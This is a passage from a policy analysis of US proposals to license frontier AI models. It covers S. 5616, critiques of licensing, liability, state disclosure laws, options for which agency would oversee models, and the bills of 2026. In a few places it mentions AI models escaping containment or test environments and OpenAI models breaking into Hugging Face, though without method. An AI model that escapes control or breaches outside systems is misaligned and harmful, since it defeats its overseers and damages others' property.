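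A more serious problem is that a small company can build a dangerous model, which leaves a large gap in protection against the misuse that worried the senators. In Epoch AI's illustration, the newer methods reduce the cost of a final training run from about $202 million to $22 million, not counting experiments. Epoch also expects the leading models' abilities to become widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. A developer could spend $100 million and publish a model capable of guiding a beginner through making a chemical weapon, yet remain far below the $1 billion threshold.

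Ball and Ramakrishnan care more about early warning, which they consider the most important job for regulation at present. The largest companies usually reach a new ability first, so a government that watches them closely learns of it early, even if it cannot stop others from catching up. The events of 2026 support this view, since the most alarming behavior appeared inside large companies, in models that outsiders could not examine.

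Ball and Ramakrishnan propose who the law should cover but take no position on what it should require. Congress could require large companies to report on their internal models without requiring the permit to develop AI that Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed. It could also keep the four senators' license for individual releases and apply it to developers of any size that wanted to publish the weights of a model above some computing threshold. Together, these rules would cover both internal use and open release. Congress would again have to decide where to set the threshold, but only for models with published weights, which nobody could recall.

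## The case against federal licensing

Some critics would drop the senators' proposed licensing requirement rather than revise it. They expect licensing to shield the largest AI companies from competition, slow American developers while China catches up, and discourage people from releasing models openly. They also doubt that officials could carry out the test that a license would depend on.

Few of these critics were talking about the framework itself, but PYMNTS's *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say*, from the week the framework was released, includes two who were. Nicholas Reese of New York University thought the main difficulty would be defining which kinds and uses of AI the plan covered. He also objected to a new agency, which he said would add a layer of approval for the military and intelligence services. Jon Clay of the cybersecurity firm Trend Micro said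 other countries were moving quickly and the United States should not hold back its own developers. But he accepted oversight of advances that pose "a material threat to humanity or U.S. critical infrastructure", which is close to the test the senators proposed.

There is even less criticism of S. 5616 by name, probably because the bill lapsed after two weeks. Opponents also had little reason to single out the framework after May 2024, when Schumer's group published a policy roadmap without a licensing plan. The Competitive Enterprise Institute welcomed the omission in *Senate AI Working Group's Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*. Most serious arguments therefore concern AI licensing in general, and some apply to the senators' text better than others.

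### Established companies and new ones

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for AI licenses at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Free-market groups were suspicious. Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* warned that the cost of compliance would keep competitors out. A later article from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) doesn't doubt Altman's sincerity but makes the same point, that OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb the cost of government approval much more easily than a startup can. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House committee that "paperwork favors the powerful", a phrase he had borrowed.

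The senators' answer was to cover only the largest models. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts just five to ten American firms that build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford the paperwork. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Reaching the threshold takes

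10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours,

which costs about $139 million. An evaluation costing $5 million would add less than 4 percent.

Waiting would hurt a new company more than the paperwork would. If the company spends $15 million a month on staff and computing, a full 90-day review under the bill would cost it $45 million while it has nothing to sell. Google could rely on revenue from its other products during the review.

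The objection is much stronger for companies that adapt someone else's model, because S. 5616 treats anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as a developer. At the same prices, the small fine-tuning run in the earlier example costs the startup about $139, yet the startup would have to give the office a full evaluation. The bill's definition of a "person" includes individuals, so a hobbyist would have the same duty and could face a daily fine, though the Under Secretary could keep it small.

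The sponsors' promise not to bar new entrants would not have helped them, because it was in the "Sense of Congress" part of the U.S. Senate text, which states an opinion and is not binding. An exemption for small changes would have helped new companies far more, provided it excluded fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards, since that can also be cheap.

### China and the cost of delay

Seven weeks after the framework came out, Thierer (2024) testified to Congress's Joint Economic Committee. Its chair, Martin Heinrich, was one of the four senators to whom Romney and his colleagues had addressed their letter. Thierer argued that China would win if fear led the United States to slow its AI industry. He wanted Congress to declare a "learning period", a moratorium on new AI agencies, licensing schemes and open-ended liability. Existing laws on consumer protection, civil rights and national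 security would still apply, and officials could fill gaps as they found them.

One of his precedents was a 2004 law that protected the young commercial human spaceflight industry. Congress limited regulators' power to set rules for the safety of people on board, who had chosen to take the risk, but the Federal Aviation Administration continued to license launches to protect people on the ground. The example is therefore less helpful to his case than it looks, because the senators were worried about people who had not chosen to take the risk.

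In that testimony, Thierer said American companies were still ahead. Ten months later, he said in a statement published by the R Street Institute that he was "stunned" at how fast China had caught up. China's DeepSeek had released R1, an open model that competed well with leading American ones at a lower cost. Neil Chilson (2026) of the Abundance Institute, another critic of AI regulation, cited further reports of Chinese gains in House testimony in June 2026.

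China narrowed the gap while the United States had no licensing law, so the absence of one did not protect the American lead. Thierer could fairly reply that a shorter lead makes any delay more damaging. If a rival is six months behind, a 90-day review uses up half of the lead in the market. It uses up less of the research lead, because neither the framework nor the bill would have stopped a company from training its next model or using the finished one internally while it waited. The company would lose sales and what it would have learned from customers during the review.

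The critics also doubt that China would follow American rules. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reports Thierer's view that catching unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" surveillance and that other countries might not cooperate. The framework's hardware reporting was milder, covering only large purchases and heavy use. His point about other countries is stronger, because although S. 5616 covered foreign developers, Commerce would have had trouble fining a laboratory in Hangzhou and could not have recalled a file the laboratory had posted. Commerce could easily have enforced the rules against an American startup that adapted the file.

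The bill's baseline would have made this worse. Because it left out other covered models, the office could have prohibited an American release even when an equally dangerous Chinese model was free to download.

### Open release

IBM has opposed AI licensing for years. Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer, told one of Schumer's forums that the country did not need licensing and that she did not consider AI an existential risk. In June 2024 Chris Padilla, who ran IBM's government affairs, repeated the company's position to Roll Call and other reporters, though he was discussing licensing in general, not the senators' framework. Padilla argued that many developers examining an open system will find more dangers than one company checking its own product. He compared open AI with Linux, the open-source operating system that runs on IBM's mainframes.

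The comparison between open models and Linux only partly works. Programmers can read Linux's code, find a flaw and send everyone a correction. Nobody can read a model's billions of weights in the same way, and someone who wants the dangerous version can decline the correction. Outside researchers do find problems in open models that the developer missed, but they can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

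*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argues more broadly that restricting access would concentrate power. The strongest models would be left to those rich enough to train them or ruthless enough to steal them, and the essay warns that such groups could become more powerful than any state. This is a good reason not to assume that closed models are safe. It is a weaker response to the senators' main concern, because a small terrorist group usually can't spend $139 million on training, and stealing a model is harder than downloading one.

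The framework did allow open release of low-risk models, but an opponent would still dislike having to ask permission and would expect it to be granted less often over time. As models improve, more of them will be capable enough in chemistry and biology to fail a strict test, especially if evaluators assume that users will remove the safeguards. By its fifth year, a system that initially licensed open models might license almost none of the leading ones.

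S. 5616 counted open-source release as deployment and gave it no separate standard. An official who judged a model by its safeguards might have allowed the permanent release of a dangerous one, while an official who assumed the safeguards would be removed might have prohibited a model that was safe enough to offer through a website. The framework's tiers were better suited to this problem. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also favors a middle course, letting developers publish weights where they can manage the risk responsibly. It reports that open models catch up with closed ones within a few months, so restricting one release may not delay the risk for long.

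Withholding model weights also helps China less than critics suggest, because Chinese companies and the Chinese military can copy published weights for free.

### A test that officials may get wrong

The AEI article, written about a 2026 White House plan to vet models, points out that developers cannot eliminate their own models' false statements, known as hallucinations, despite having full access. It questions how a government program could then certify a model as "safe" and concludes that the result would be "at most a false sense of security".

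The framework's evaluators would have looked only at the four dangers, and a model can invent court cases without being able to help anyone make a chemical weapon. But testing for those dangers is hard too. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology said that federal proposals relied on things that did not yet exist, including evaluation methods and a system of certified assessors. It expected these to take years to build, while S. 5616 gave its office one year from enactment.

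Some invented numbers show what an imperfect test would do. Suppose 30 models come up for review and one is truly dangerous. The test catches a dangerous model 80 percent of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10 percent of the time. On average it flags

(1 × 0.8) + (29 × 0.1) = 3.7 models,

of which 2.9 are safe. So nearly four in five of the flagged models are harmless, and the dangerous one still has a 20 percent chance of going out with the government's approval. A supporter would accept three needless delays to improve the odds of preventing a mass killing. An opponent would answer that officials can't know these error rates, since almost no one has ever seen a true case, and that they will block too much because the public blames them for disasters and not for products that never appeared.

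Companies might also challenge a prohibition in court as a restraint on speech. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), which supports restricting dangerous models, examines this First Amendment risk. When officials license speech in advance, as some cities once did with films, the Supreme Court has required quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech. If they do, the framework would have been vulnerable to such a challenge because it included no deadline or appeal. S. 5616 set deadlines for officials but not for court review.

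### Liability through the courts

Padilla's alternative was to hold developers and users legally responsible for the harm they cause. IBM has kept this position. In April 2025, the Daily Tribune (2025), a Philippine newspaper, reported a company official's three principles: regulate risky uses instead of algorithms, make AI's creators and users accountable, and support open innovation instead of licenses. In a May 2026 Fox Business interview, *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, Krishna gave the example of banking, where regulators already supervise payments whether or not a bank uses AI. That approach works for banks, but no regulator supervises a terrorist's use of AI, which is left to the police.

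Liability has advantages over federal licensing because it needs no compute threshold and makes the developer, who knows more about the model than any official, decide how careful to be. The Center for Humane Technology's *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* argues that liability makes safety profitable and creates a market for security and auditing tools.

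The trouble is that a company can lose only what it has. Take the earlier example, in which releasing a model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, roughly the value that federal agencies use when they weigh safety rules, the attack costs $10 trillion and the added risk costs $1 billion a year. A developer worth $20 billion, however, faces an expected loss of at most

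$20 billion ÷ 10,000 = $2 million a year.

Fear of a lawsuit would justify spending only $2 million on prevention when the danger justifies up to $1 billion. The victims would also have to prove that the model made the difference, and that the company should pay for a crime someone else committed. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* discusses proposals for punitive damages to address catastrophes that no insurer can cover. Companies would pay heavily for smaller accidents that could have been much worse, while they still have the money.

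Opponents of licensing do not agree on liability either. Thierer's moratorium would have covered open-ended liability. Consumer Choice Center's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Gets AI Policy Wrong* criticizes a proposal to let people sue developers over defective design, predicting that startups would stay out and open-source communities would retreat. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from civil suits if they publish details about their models, according to VentureBeat. Liability has had influential backers as a replacement for licensing, but Congress has not settled on what form it should take.

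Under this system, a court would usually have no role before a release. Fear of the consequences might be all that kept the developer in the earlier example from releasing its chemical-weapons model.

### Disclosure laws

Disclosure requirements have had more political success. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, Scott Wiener, who wrote it, introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which passed the California Senate by 37 votes to 0, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). It became law in September 2025. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the framework and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model on release, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also send the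 state summaries of the risks from internal use, which the framework would not have covered.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to drop that ban and bring the text close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

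This fits the pattern CSIS found in a review of state efforts up to June 2026, in which the strictest bills failed and those that resembled what companies already did became law. By August 2026 three states had such laws, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). But the White House could oppose even a modest bill. Pluribus News reported in *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure* that a Republican AI safety bill in Utah, Romney's home state, was probably dead after the administration opposed it.

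Some opponents of heavy regulation now want a federal law, mainly to replace state laws. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, supports a national framework only if it overrides state laws. Semafor reported that a House draft from June 2026 would override state laws on model development for three years, while requiring audits and incident reports. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that Congress could cancel the state laws at once and then wait years for the federal tests meant to replace them.

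Under SB 53, the developer of the chemical-weapons model would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment, and reporters, customers and rivals might raise an alarm. The law also requires companies to follow their own plans. If the developer's plan ruled out releasing such a model, a release would break the law, with a fine of at most $1 million per violation. If the plan was vague enough to permit the release, the state could not prevent it.

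### Voluntary commitments

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary program for companies to share models with federal evaluators. The order expressly ruled out reading it as a basis for mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to the Hoover Institution. But soon afterward, on June 12, the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public, according to the Institute for Law & AI. In August the administration finished another voluntary framework but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls that framework voluntary "in name only", and Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote the same month that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria".

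Critics of licensing also object to restrictions imposed without a statute. Juan Londono argued that an administration that answers every advance in AI with panic and heavier rules hardly has a policy. He has a point, and it also supports the senators' case. Under S. 5616, companies would have known which five risks mattered, received an explanation of any prohibition, and had a right of appeal. Without a statute, they faced something like a license with none of those protections.

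The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026, is the largest attempt at self-regulation so far. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

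Outside auditors would improve on company reports, which Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said had "proven insufficient" after the containment failures of that summer. They could also examine a model while it is still inside the company, earlier than the framework's evaluators would have. But an auditor the company hires and pays has a reason to avoid conflict with it, and a developer that has not signed does not need an auditor. If an auditor did find that a model could guide a beginner through making a chemical weapon, the company could still release it. Only the administration could object, using the same unpublished criteria it was already using.

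## Which part of government should hold the power

In the text that AGORA archived, the four senators offered Congress four options for where to place oversight, without ranking them: an interagency committee, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency. Whichever Congress chose, they wanted AI scientists and engineers to work alongside experts on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, with some of the staff on loan from other agencies. Most of the federal AI bills that followed the framework would give new powers to Commerce.

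The overseer would need classified knowledge about weapons, skill in testing AI models and the legal power to stop a company. No part of the government had all three in April 2024, so Congress would have had to supply what was missing under any of the four options.

### A committee modeled on CFIUS

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States mostly serves to make other agencies decide together. The Treasury Department chairs it, and the other voting members come from six departments, including Defense and Energy, and two White House offices. When a foreign company wants to buy an American one, Treasury picks an agency that knows the industry to help lead the case. The intelligence agencies assess the buyer. The members then consider what is sensitive about the American company and what harm the buyer could do with it. They can clear the deal, negotiate conditions or refer it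 to the president, who alone can prohibit it. Most companies whose deals raise concerns accept conditions or withdraw, so presidents have prohibited only about a dozen deals since Congress gave them the power in 1988.

A similar committee would suit the framework's tiered license. If a model could guide a beginner through making a chemical weapon, the Department of Energy's laboratories could check the chemistry, the FBI could judge who might misuse the model, and the committee could agree to release it only to drug companies. The experts would also stay at their own agencies. A nuclear weapons designer has little reason to move to a small AI office, but might spend a few weeks on a case.

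The main objection to a committee like CFIUS is that it would have to judge a technology rather than a buyer, and it would have no laboratory for doing so. The usual members of CFIUS also don't include the Department of Health and Human Services, which has much of the government's expertise on pandemics, so Congress would have had to change the membership.

Committees can also deadlock. In December 2024, CFIUS told President Biden that its members could not agree on whether to let Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. Biden blocked the deal in January 2025, and Donald Trump let a version of it go ahead that June. A developer might reasonably fear that a committee like this would decide its case for political reasons.

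The developer would also have trouble challenging the result. Courts cannot review a president's decision to block a foreign investment. But in 2014 an appeals court ruled that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that had to give up its wind farms in Oregon, was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence. Congress could have given AI developers stronger rights, but that would have made the committee less like CFIUS.

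### The Commerce Department

The senators suggested that Commerce could use two of its agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Bureau of Industry and Security. NIST, which studies measurement and publishes mostly voluntary standards, knew more about testing AI. The bureau, which controls exports, had experience enforcing rules. It can refuse a license, and people who knowingly export without one can go to prison.

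NIST was new to frontier models. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute there after Biden's executive order of October 2023. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, but it had no power to stop a release. Basu's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* describes NIST as a "nonregulatory agency" with supporters in both parties.

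In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on national security and American competitiveness. The center kept testing models, including Chinese ones, but remained small. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, puts CAISI's appropriation at $15 million. Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte proposed $100 million a year, which the FAQ calls an order of magnitude more, though it is less than seven times as much.

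Some invented numbers show why size matters. Suppose 30 models a year need a review, and each review takes six specialists three months. The office needs

30 × 6 × 0.25 = 45 specialists

working on nothing else all year. S. 5616 allowed up to 50 special hires, so nearly all of them would have been busy with reviews, leaving few to write standards or consider appeals.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has stronger powers, but they apply to exports. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a license to send the unpublished weights of certain models abroad, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the framework. Published weights were exempt because American export rules generally do not cover information that anyone can get. A developer would therefore have needed a license to send unpublished weights to a customer in India, but not to post them online. Congress would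 have had to pass a new law before Commerce could use these powers to restrict open release.

Officials can sometimes get around this limit. In June 2026, the Trump administration's Commerce Department quickly stopped the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 by using export controls, under a law that Congress had written for a different purpose.

Nicholas Reese, who had worked on technology policy at the Department of Homeland Security, objected to both the Commerce option and a new agency. He told PYMNTS that neither Commerce nor NIST was built for oversight. He thought Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office might be a better fit.

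That office knew about the relevant dangers. The same month, it finished a report on how AI could make chemical and biological threats worse, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. But it mostly helped cities and border officials detect dangerous materials, and it did not regulate companies either. Homeland Security's closest experience with regulating companies was in another office, which inspected chemical plants for security until Congress let the program lapse in July 2023. Congress had also created the weapons office with a five-year limit and had been extending it for short periods, so a permanent licensing system there would have been insecure.

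A later House bill would give Homeland Security a different role. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Developers would have to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most advanced systems, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. This role suits a department that deals with emergencies. However, the bill would not require anyone to examine a model before release, and a shutdown order would not affect copies of published weights.

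Commerce also has a conflict of interest, because its main purpose is to help American businesses grow. Its export officials already face this conflict when they refuse a sale that would bring in billions of dollars. But a secretary who answers to a president eager to beat China might pressure reviewers to approve a model, and an office inside the department would have little protection from that pressure.

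### The Energy Department

The Energy Department runs 17 national laboratories, three of which design and maintain nuclear weapons. It owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers and employs thousands of people cleared to access nuclear secrets. The senators cited this experience, including the department's handling of "restricted data", a legal category that covers the design of nuclear weapons.

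Secrecy makes testing hard for anyone outside the Department of Energy. An evaluator must know what a correct weapon design looks like to judge whether a model has produced one. A tester at NIST without the right clearance could not tell a real design from a convincing but wrong one. A correct answer might also be secret by law, even if it came from a commercial chatbot. Biden's executive order told the Department of Energy to develop tools for testing whether AI models could add to nuclear, biological and chemical threats, and the department has helped Anthropic test its models for nuclear risks.

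The Department of Energy also has some experience as a regulator. It approves certain exports of natural gas and nuclear technology and sets efficiency standards for appliances. None of this gave it authority over AI companies, so Congress would have had to grant it, as it would have for Commerce.

Hawley and Blumenthal wanted an independent body in their 2023 plan, but their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would give the role to the Department of Energy. The department would run a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers would have to provide whatever it requested, including the model's weights. A company that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

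The bill makes cooperation a condition of release, but it does not expressly let the Department of Energy block a release because of a bad test result. A developer could submit the chemical-weapons model for testing and, even if the model failed every test, still argue that it had complied. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders to vote on AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

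One reason for caution with this option is that the Atomic Energy Commission, the Energy Department's predecessor, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics said it went easy on the industry it was trying to build. In 1974, Congress abolished the commission and gave reactor licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Research and weapons work went to a separate agency and then, in 1977, to the Energy Department.

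Energy is now promoting AI in much the same way. In November 2025 Trump put it in charge of the Genesis Mission, a program to build AI for science, and several leading AI companies joined as partners. If Energy also licensed those companies' models, it would be judging products its own program relied on. It seems better for Energy to work out how to test models and pass the methods to a regulator, as Rick Stevens suggested in 2023.

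### A new agency

The senators' reason for a new agency was that the risks "do not fit neatly within existing agency jurisdictions". They named no model for it, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a natural comparison because it licenses private companies to operate dangerous facilities. Five commissioners lead it, no more than three of them from the same party. Its engineers review a reactor's design before construction, and its inspectors work at the plant once it is running. The industry pays most of the commission's costs through fees.

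An AI agency built this way would have had a clear duty and its own experts. It could have kept inspecting a developer after approving a model, whereas the framework described only one evaluation, before release. Its bipartisan membership might also have made sudden policy changes less likely when a new president took office.

Opponents can point to the same commission, which did not approve construction of any new reactors between 1978 and 2012. High costs, weak demand for electricity and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island explain much of this, but the record still gives some support to critics who expect a safety regulator to block too much.

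New agencies also take time to set up. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau didn't open until a year later and had no Senate-confirmed director until July 2013. An AI agency on that schedule would have missed several generations of models. It would also have had to compete with Commerce, Energy and the intelligence agencies for the few people who understood both AI and weapons.

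As a middle option, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* recommends that Commerce sponsor a new federally funded research center run by an outside organization. The Federation believes no federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth that the work requires. Such centers can usually pay more and hire faster than an agency. This would help with the shortage of experts but would not settle who decides on a release, because a research center has no power to regulate.

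### The mixture in S. 5616

In December 2024 the senators combined two of their options by putting the AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department and staffing it partly with people lent by the Energy Department, the National Security Agency and six other agencies.

The sponsors' comparison with CFIUS is weaker than it sounds. CFIUS members decide together, and any of them can argue against clearing a deal. The employees lent under S. 5616 would have worked for the Under Secretary, who could have overruled all of them. In April, the senators had recommended borrowed experts for every option, so the idea of lending staff did not come only from the committee model. They mostly chose a Commerce office that could get help from elsewhere.

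The office would also have been separate from NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, both of which the framework had suggested using. Its Under Secretary would have had the same rank as the heads of both. Commerce might have ended up with NIST running voluntary tests of models, the bureau controlling exports and the new office reviewing releases, possibly all for the same model.

Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had already divided the testing among agencies, but it gave none of them the power to block a release. The AI Safety Institute became the main point of contact for companies seeking voluntary tests. The NSA would run classified tests for cyber threats, and the Department of Energy would handle nuclear and radiological risks. This is probably a better use of the agencies than borrowing one person from each, because the tests need secure computers and whole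 teams. S. 5616 would have allowed a similar arrangement because it required the agencies to work together, but it did not assign the tests.

### Where later proposals put the power

By 2026 lawmakers had many more ideas about what an overseer should do, but most still chose Commerce.

| Proposal | Body | Power over release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Energy | No release unless the developer takes part in testing | Introduced September 2025 |
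| Secure A.I. Development Act (Warner) | Risk board based at NIST, with models going to the NSA | NSA gets the model 21 days before release | Introduced in 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan and Obernolte) | Commerce | Temporary orders in an emergency | Introduced July 2026; sent to House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Homeland Security | Emergency orders to slow or shut down a system | Introduced July 2026 |
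| Senate talks (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | Not settled | Government could block some models; companies could go to court | Stalled in September 2026 |
| AI Safety Board bill (Warner) | Board in Commerce | Board gets the model 45 days before release | Cruz blocked it on September 29, 2026 |
| Cantwell framework | NIST writes the standards | No release before an independent audit | Outline published October 2026 |

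Any bill that Congress has not passed will lapse when the current session ends in early January 2027, as S. 5616 did two years earlier.

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Obernolte, a California Republican, began with a long draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would have written CAISI into law. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee separately approved Obernolte's bill to do the same, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The text published by the committee (2026) renames the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and keeps it inside NIST. A statute would make the center harder for a later administration to abolish but would not by itself make it a regulator.

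The two representatives then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which does include a regulator. As Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains, the secretary of commerce would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security to write the rules and receive reports. The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but adds duties for companies with more money:

- Every developer of a frontier model would publish a report on its abilities and risks before or when it releases the model.
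- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years would also publish a safety plan, follow it and have an outside auditor check it every year.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would have to hire an independent verification organization. This organization could see the company's unredacted records at any time and would keep judging whether its safeguards were good enough.

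Commerce would license these verification organizations, whereas the four senators had wanted the government to approve each model.

An inspector that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. An incident counts only if the model contributed to it by helping with a weapon, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

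These orders would have worked well against OpenAI's research model in July 2026, because they cover internal use. They would do less about the chemical-weapons model described earlier. A developer that spent $139 million on training would be in the lowest tier, so it would need no audit and could publish its report and the weights on the same day. People would already have copies by the time the secretary found an imminent risk, whereas the framework would have required the developer to wait for a license before releasing the weights.

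The bill would also limit improvised restrictions, because no other federal official could restrict a frontier model by citing imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still cite a different reason, such as foreign access, as one did with Fable 5. The White House's voluntary program for reviewing models had not made its decisions predictable either. Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner of Virginia, complained in August 2026 that its standards were opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

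The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). According to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026), Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models. Trahan was still revising the bill in November.

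### Warner's board and the stalled Senate talks

Warner tried two arrangements within a few months. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reported that his first bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act, would require the government to test the most advanced models before release. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would create an AI risk board at NIST, but developers would send their models' weights to the NSA at least 21 days before release. Companies that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. The NSA has secure computers and cyber expertise, but it is a spy agency, and some companies might be reluctant to give it a copy of their most valuable product.

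By late September Warner had a shorter bill. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the bill's AI Safety Board, which would sit in the Commerce Department, set enforceable technical standards and get access to new models at least 45 days before release. Developers would report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

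On September 29 Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the growing number of different state laws, and warned against legislating in haste. Warner, who had called the bill "as pared down as possible", promised to keep pushing it, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

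Cruz objected to Commerce partly over who would check its decisions. The same objection would have applied to S. 5616, because a developer could appeal the Under Secretary's decision only to the secretary of the same department. The FRONTIER Act addresses this better by giving developers a hearing and a right to go to court.

Cruz was already negotiating a bill that would let the government stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe. He was working with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarizes a Reuters report on the talks, based on two Senate aides and two other people. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes, and companies could challenge a decision to block a model in federal court. The negotiators had not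 agreed on how much power officials should have or who would run the safety tests.

Of the later Senate proposals, this was the closest to the four senators' original idea, and it had the majority leader's support. It might also have protected companies better than the framework would have. But the senators published no text. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 11 that they disagreed over how far to go. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Cruz said his committee could take up a bill only in the session after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

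### Who would run the tests

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, released her own proposal on October 7. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) would have NIST write enforceable standards in coordination with other agencies. A developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that the model met the standards. They would cover weapons, loss of human control, and AI agents that escape from test environments. Cantwell also wanted separate standards for open-source models.

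Her audit would delay a release much as the framework's license would have. But NIST has no tradition of punishing companies, so Congress would have to give it new powers or let another agency enforce its standards. Reese's point about Commerce is strongest here, because a good measurement agency depends on companies sharing what they know, and they may share less if the same agency can block their products.

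A private auditor can also be a weak point. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to do the first assessments, because a market of independent assessors will take time to develop. It would let approved private companies take over gradually, but insists that the government always be able to act if they fail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that, with only about five leading laboratories to assess, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

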